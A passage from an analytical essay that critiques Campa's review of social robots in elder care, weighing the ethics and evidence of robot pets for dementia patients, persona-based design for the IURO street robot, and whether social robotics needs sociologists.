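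Wang and colleagues distinguish willingly suspending disbelief from having a quick impression that the robot is alive and never examining it more slowly and critically. Only the second case needs a special exception, so the exception applies to fewer people than Campa implies, and to some of them only on some days.

What staff tell patients about the robot also matters. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff or researchers introduced it. Four clearly presented it as a robot, two were neutral, and in one the staff treated it like a human baby. Staff did not always stick to an honest introduction. In one hospital, a staff member explained that Paro was a robot with sensors in its whiskers, but staff also told a patient there that it seemed to like him. None of the studies reported a debriefing afterwards.

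Wang and colleagues recommend telling patients in simple terms what the robot does, and going along with mistaken beliefs without encouraging them. This would stop staff from lying, but the robot's purring and breathing would still suggest that it was alive.

### How much good do the robots do?

The case for an exception depends on the size of the benefit, and Campa offers little evidence about that. He cites two studies without giving their samples or results. To judge by their titles, Odetti and colleagues (2007) ran "preliminary experiments" on whether people with early dementia would accept animal-shaped robots, and Moyle and colleagues (2013) ran a pilot randomised trial on emotional expression. People can accept a robot that doesn't reduce their anxiety, and a pilot trial usually tests whether a larger trial is practical. Campa says only that robots "may" help, which is about as much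 as he could conclude from such studies.

Much of the later evidence is still descriptive. Of the 26 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, with 558 participants in total, 17 reported better mood or less distress, but only nine quantified psychological and social changes. The table gives the statistically significant results, followed by the three largest studies.

| Robot | People with dementia | Result |
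|---|---|---|
| NAO, a small humanoid | 9 | More signs of pleasure (significant) |
| Eva, a talking robot | 9 | Fewer delusions, less agitation and euphoria (significant) |
| Pleo, a robot dinosaur | 9 | Greater alertness (significant) |
| Telenoid, operated remotely | 3 | Better communication (significant) |
| LOVOT | 42 | Higher well-being (not significant) |
| Robot cats and dogs | 83 | Fewer psychiatric symptoms (not significant) |
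| Paro | 138 | Responses varied between individuals |

Every significant result came from a study with nine participants or fewer. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small sample. The Telenoid result is also weak evidence about robots as companions, since a human operator was speaking through the machine.

Human company makes the other results harder to interpret too. Of the 22 studies that reported whether a carer, researcher or other helper was present, 20 had one in the room. A patient who cheers up during half an hour with a nurse and a robot seal may be responding to the nurse. To separate the robot's effect from the nurse's, researchers would have to compare the robot with the same amount of attention from a person, and with a soft toy that does not move.

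The robots may still be useful. Wang and colleagues studied what patients believe about robots and excluded trials that did not describe patients' reactions, so their review could have missed good evidence of effectiveness. But the review gives little support for justifying deception by a large and proven benefit.

Sixteen of the studies reported that patients communicated more with other people or took part in more activities. Sparrow had noted in a 2002 footnote that pets give people something to talk about, which he thought was one of the few benefits a robot pet could plausibly provide. Two residents can discuss a robot cat without either believing it is alive, so if conversation is the main benefit, care homes could provide it without deceiving anyone.

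### What the review leaves out

Campa had more to draw on than Sparrow and Blackford. The reference list of *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) has at least 197 entries, including Sharkey and Sharkey's *Granny and the robots* (2012) and Sorell and Draper's *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), which both came out before his review.

Campa's most obvious omission is privacy. He quotes Flandorfer on surveillance systems without comment, but a system that detects every fall has to monitor people even in the bathroom. Sparrow and Sparrow mention the problem but set it aside for lack of space. They add that some people might prefer a machine to a series of strangers checking on them, and that remote monitoring could lead carers to neglect their relationship with the person in their care.

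It can also be unclear who is responsible when these systems make mistakes. If a robot reminds someone to take a pill they have already taken, the fault could lie with the manufacturer, the nurse who entered the schedule or the care home that relied on the robot. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that ordinary rules on product safety and liability apply to robots. Those rules are easier to apply when a motor breaks than when a carer stops checking because the robot seemed reliable.

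People can also become emotionally dependent on a robot. Wang and colleagues report that one person with dementia screamed and searched for a robot dog when staff took it away to clean it and change its battery. Others became distressed because they thought a meowing robot cat wanted something they couldn't give it. These patients suffered because the robots seemed alive, so a more lifelike design could make the problem worse.

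Campa also passes over the main argument of the paper from which he takes his definition of a social robot, Darling's case for protecting social robots by law, much as the law protects animals from abuse. She argues that people respond to these robots as if they were alive, without claiming that robots can suffer, and draws on Kant's view that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people. If the same is true of robots, a ban on abusing them would protect people, especially children, who may not clearly distinguish a robot dog from a real one. Whether cruelty carries over from robots to people is an empirical question, and a ban would restrict what owners may do with their own property. Sparrow's later view avoids the empirical question, since he thinks cruelty to a robot is a vice even without further effects, but the law does not normally punish a vice that harms nobody.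 *Social Robots and Society* distinguishes theories that base moral consideration on a robot's properties from those that base it on how people relate to the robot. Darling's case is closer to the second kind, and in a care home it would apply less to vandals than to staff who want to switch off or replace a robot that a resident regards as a pet.

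## Do engineers need sociologists to build social robots?

Campa thinks developers should study how people will react to a robot before they build it, and that they will need sociologists and psychologists to do this well. For example, someone has to watch residents or talk to them to find out how they will react when a robot cat goes away for cleaning. He argues this in part five of the review, using two design tools and one robot.

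### From pedestrians to personas

The robot, which asks pedestrians for directions because it has no map, comes from the Interactive Urban Robot project (IURO). Campa's source is a conference paper by Złotowski, Weiss and Tscheligi (2011), *Interaction Scenarios for HRI in Public Space*.

The team first analysed three studies in which people asked pedestrians for directions, to learn whom people choose to approach and what the person they approach does next. They noted the pedestrians' age range, profession, education and language skills, and asked participants why they had chosen those pedestrians. Campa calls these "pedestrian interviews", but in the passage he quotes, the interviewees are the people who asked for directions, the role the robot would later take. One of the most important factors in the success of an exchange was whether the pedestrian was a local.

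Złotowski and colleagues used these data to create personas and scenarios for them. Personas let designers think about concrete users instead of an "average user" who does not exist, and a team often creates several to cover the range of people it expects. Designers can then go through each scenario and list what the robot must be able to do.

Two personas invented for this report illustrate the method. Renate is a 61-year-old pharmacist who has lived in the district for thirty years and speaks only German. Callum is a 24-year-old student from Leeds who arrived yesterday and speaks only English. The robot is looking for the town hall.

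1. The robot stops Renate and asks in German. She points down the street and tells it to turn left at the old post office, which is now a café. The robot must be able to follow a pointing arm. It also needs a follow-up question, such as how many streets to count before turning.
2. The robot stops Callum and asks in German, which he doesn't understand. It tries English, and he says he is lost too. The robot must be able to switch languages and end a useless conversation politely.
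3. The designers compare the two stories and decide that the robot should first ask whether the person knows the area.

An "average" pedestrian, halfway between Renate and Callum, would have told the designers none of this.

The finding about locals is hard to apply because a robot cannot see where someone lives. If its designers program it to infer this from clothes or skin colour, it will pass over residents who look foreign, some of whom may have lived there as long as Renate. A sociologist would probably notice this problem early. This is a better argument for Campa's view than his own, which is about collecting demographic data.

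IURO's development took three years. In *The Interactive Urban Robot*, Weiss, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) describe studies of its appearance, communication, feedback and movement among people, followed by a field trial. The resulting robot was life-sized, looked human-like, approached pedestrians from the side and gave spoken feedback, according to the Center for Human-Computer Interaction's *Human Robot Interaction in Public Spaces*. The studies of appearance and movement probably shaped these features more than the personas did, since the personas described the pedestrians.

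### Were the researchers engineers?

Campa argues from this example that researchers must adopt a sociological or psychological perspective "even when they are basically trained as engineers", because creating personas starts with the demographics of a population. He finds it "not difficult to predict" that as robots become more sophisticated, engineers will need systematic help from trained sociologists and psychologists to create personas and scenarios and to "teach" humanoids how to behave. He doesn't explain how the二 second claim follows from the first. Presumably, more capable robots will interact with more kinds of people in more kinds of situations, and the sociology that engineers have taught themselves will no longer be enough.

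The team behind his example does not fit this picture. Astrid Weiss has a master's degree in sociology and a doctorate in social sciences and human-computer interaction, according to her TU Wien profile, *Astrid Weiss*. She completed her dissertation, on evaluating human-robot interaction, in 2010 (according to a second TU Wien profile), the year before the paper appeared. Manfred Tscheligi has a master's degree in business informatics and a doctorate in social and economic science with a specialization in applied computer science, according to *Author Biographies*. Jakub Złotowski received his doctorate in human-robot interaction in 2015, and his biography in *The role of anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* lists his fields as human-computer interaction, social psychology, cognitive science and machine learning.

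Campa's wording ("even when") does not strictly mean that these three were engineers. But he goes on to define social robotics as the study of human-robot interaction "undertaken by engineers", and his only worked example does not fit that definition. The collaboration he predicts had already happened five years before he wrote, partly through one person's education across fields.

This gives Campa some support, because a project that sent a robot out to talk to strangers did have a sociologist on the team. But one conference paper is thin support for a forecast about a whole field, and this one does not show that the project needed a sociologist. A careful engineer can record four demographic facts and ask people why they stopped a particular passer-by. To show that sociological training makes a difference, researchers would have to compare robots from teams with and without it, and Campa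 cites no such comparison.

### How much social science is there in social robotics?

Studies of the wider literature give Campa more support. Mejia and Kajikawa (2017), in *Bibliometric Analysis of Social Robotics Research*, used citations to map about 3,300 articles on social robotics, 2.3% of the robotics literature they collected. According to Henschel and colleagues, Mejia and Kajikawa concluded that the social sciences are "hardly represented" in this research, although ideas about sociality are central to it.

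Some articles in Mejia and Kajikawa's sample have little to do with social robots in Campa's sense. There are 340 on swarm robotics, in which many simple robots coordinate like insects, and 169 on assessing robotic surgery. Together these make up about 15% of the total, and they are unlikely to cite much sociology. Without them, the social sciences might look slightly better represented.

Their list of the most-cited works also shows that roboticists read some social science. *The Media Equation*, a 1996 book on how people treat computers and televisions like real people, is second with 186 citations. *The Hidden Dimension*, the anthropologist Edward T. Hall's 1966 book on how people use the space around them, is fourth with 110. These citations are evidence of influence but not of collaboration, since an engineer can use Hall's book to decide how close a robot should come to a stranger without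 working with an anthropologist.

It is also unclear which social science is missing. Henschel and colleagues searched the proceedings of a leading conference on human-robot interaction and found 947 results for robotics and 143 for psychology. They do not mention a figure for sociology. They recommend more psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience, and see especially rich opportunities in cognitive neuroscience. They work in psychology and neuroscience, while Campa, a sociologist, recommends sociologists. Both may be right, but the shortage that Mejia and Kajikawa found does not show which discipline should fill it. Henschel and colleagues add that psychologists are still struggling to reproduce many of their field's published findings, so roboticists who borrow its methods should also adopt its recent reforms.

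Campa later tried to measure the connection himself. In *Social Robots: A Bridge Between the Two Cultures* (Campa, 2020), a conference paper that came out in January 2021, he first estimates how often the phrase "social robots" appeared in English-language books in 2008, the last year his source covered. Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how common a phrase is in scanned books, gave a relative frequency of 0.0000003649%. The books for that year contained 19,482,936,409 words, so:

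0.0000003649 × 0.01 × 19,482,936,409 ≈ 71

(The 0.01 converts the percentage into a fraction.) The collection had 206,272 books from 2008, so even if each use came from a different book, only about one in 2,900 contained the phrase. Campa notes that robotics engineers mostly publish in journals and conference proceedings, which this count largely excludes.

For later years, Campa searched Google Scholar and found a growing number of publications containing both "social robots" and "sociology", and a smaller but also growing number containing "social robots" and "social work". He admits that some mention one or both ideas only superficially. An engineering paper can also match the search because it cites a sociology journal. Campa gives the totals but not the proportion of publications on social robots that mention sociology. The totals could rise even if that proportion stayed the same, because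 publications on social robots were multiplying anyway.

The two publications Campa picks out as examples are sociology about robots, which he calls "robot sociology", not joint design work. Shanyang Zhao (2006) argues that humanoid robots will change how people interact with each other, and Nicola Righetti and Marco Carradore (2019) analyse about 3,000 Italian news stories about robots. An engineer could build a robot without either publication. Campa describes effective collaboration between the two cultures as still "embryonic". His counts are better evidence that sociologists have become interested in robots than that engineers have started to work with sociologists.

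### What language models change

Campa discusses personas and scenarios under the heading "the challenge of verbal interaction", and language models now handle much of that challenge. A street robot with the kind of conversation module that developers now add to care robots could talk to Callum in English without a script. This reduces the need for sociologists to help write dialogue, which was part of what Campa meant by "teaching" humanoids how to behave.

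A language model can also write the personas, producing ages, jobs and languages for ten Salzburg pedestrians in seconds. But the IURO personas summarised what researchers had learned from particular encounters, while a generated persona draws on patterns in text. It might well include the point about locals, which Złotowski and colleagues found unsurprising. It is less likely to include what nobody has written down, such as which people in a certain square never stop for strangers. Generated personas can also sound as convincing as ones based on interviews, so a design team may not notice that it has no data. A good test would be to give one team generated personas and another team researched ones, and compare their robots on the same street.

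Until someone does this, developers who use generated personas have more reason to observe what happens when real people encounter the robot. Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025), in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, put a social robot in a church. They note that most real-world studies still take place in controlled settings with participants chosen in advance, whereas people in a public space often have goals that conflict with the robot's. Better conversation does not remove such conflicts, because someone who has come to pray may not want to talk to a robot at all.

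Personas have another weakness here, because a persona is an invented user. In *What we Learn on the Streets*, Dobrosovestnova and Weiss (2024) interviewed a company that makes and runs delivery robots, and called one of their themes "People not Users". Most people who meet a delivery robot on the pavement have not ordered anything. A design team that writes personas only for customers will leave out the man with a pushchair who has to go round the robot.

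Sociology has methods for studying such people. In his 2020 paper, Campa recommends questionnaires, interviews, participant observation and ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations and keep them orderly. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) used ethnomethodology and video to study delivery robots, and drew attention to the work people on the street do to accommodate them. A robot's own records might show a smooth trip but not the pedestrians who kept stepping aside to make it smooth.

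*Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design* (Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, 2025) proposes designing robots for a place instead of a user. Designers would consider the place's local identity, its normal and exceptional activities, and how people there relate to each other and to the robot. A robot that works well on an ordinary day might therefore need to behave differently on a market day. Bilge Mutlu also edited the 2011 volume in which Campa found the IURO paper.

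Language models therefore seem to move the need for social research from writing scripts to testing and oversight. This work does not always require a sociologist, since Blair and colleagues all belong to a school of computing science. Campa was largely right about the methods robotics would need but less accurate about who would use them, because he imagined two professions working side by side, and people like Weiss belong to both.

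### Advise or be replaced

The same year, Campa published a Polish version of the review, *Roboty społeczne i praca socjalna* ("Social robots and social work"; Campa, 2016), in a social work journal. Its conclusion, which the English version lacks, discusses what sociologists and social workers should do. Campa follows Max Weber, who held that social scientists should explain what happens and why, and leave others to decide whether they like it. They may still give technical advice on how to reach a goal that someone else has chosen.

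Campa thinks it especially pointless to judge automation morally. Intellectuals have complained about the Industrial Revolution for two centuries, he writes, without changing the trend, and their complaints are now mainly a source of information about the intellectuals themselves. He concludes that social workers can no longer carry on as before. They can either work with engineers and robots or be replaced by machines, and replacement has been the more common outcome in other parts of the economy.

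He softens this almost at once by saying that social work may always need people, because its purpose is good relations between people, and that robots may only ever assist. He also gives a more practical reason for cooperation, which is that robots have to understand some clients who communicate in very limited or unusual ways. Social workers know these clients, while most engineers don't. This argument is more convincing than the threat of replacement, and it would hold even if no social worker's job were at risk.

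In his conclusion, Campa wrongly claims that automation has already led the most technologically advanced countries to introduce an unconditional basic income, and gives Finland as his example. Finland only ran a two-year trial from January 2017, in which 2,000 unemployed people received 560 euros a month and kept the money if they found a job. The government mainly wanted to know whether this would encourage them to work, which is almost the opposite of Campa's prediction that citizens will be paid to consume instead of produce. The mistake also affects his forecast that other industrial countries will probably soon follow the most advanced ones.

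His history is also too simple. Critics of the factories did not stop mechanisation, but they helped bring about laws on child labour and working hours, which changed how people worked with the machines. *Robots in society, society in robots* (Šabanović, 2010) draws on interviews with and observations of robotics researchers in the United States and Japan, most of whom believed that technology drives change and society must adapt. Šabanović proposes a framework of "mutual shaping", in which technology and society influence each other. Campa does not cite her, and his conclusion here is much like the view of the roboticists she studied. If society can shape robots, a sociologist who objects to a design may change it.

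Weber's rule is also hard to follow on a design team. An adviser can tell engineers that a robot seal will calm some patients and distress others without saying whether they should build it. But Campa wants social workers to help design machines that are "really useful" to old and disabled people, and someone has to decide whether a robot is useful if it saves staff time but leaves a resident alone for longer. The book *Culturally Sustainable Social Robotics* also calls for alliances between engineers and the social sciences and humanities, but on the grounds that engineering degrees do not yet teach people to assess and reduce the risks of social robots. Such alliances would give social scientists and humanities scholars a part in judging the technology, which Campa's reading of Weber would rule out.

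Morley, Ablett and Stenhouse (2019) object from within social work, asking whether "technicist education" is paving the way for social work robots. In Campa's 2020 summary, they argue that such education reduces social work to "repeatable, formulaic and linear" tasks, which robots can do. They think the growing literature on the subject lays the ground for replacing human staff. They worry less about unemployment than about what would happen to the profession, because robots cannot grasp the values of social justice behind it. They want social workers to reclaim a broader idea of their education and practice.

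This objection complicates Campa's advice, because writing a scenario means breaking an encounter into steps. A social worker who helps script a home visit for a robot may also be showing a manager how to run home visits without social workers. Refusing to help would not solve the problem, since engineers could write the script anyway and would probably write a worse one. Social workers would do better to join the team, both to advise on the script and to judge which parts of a visit should not be scripted, such as deciding whether a client who says everything is fine is telling the truth.
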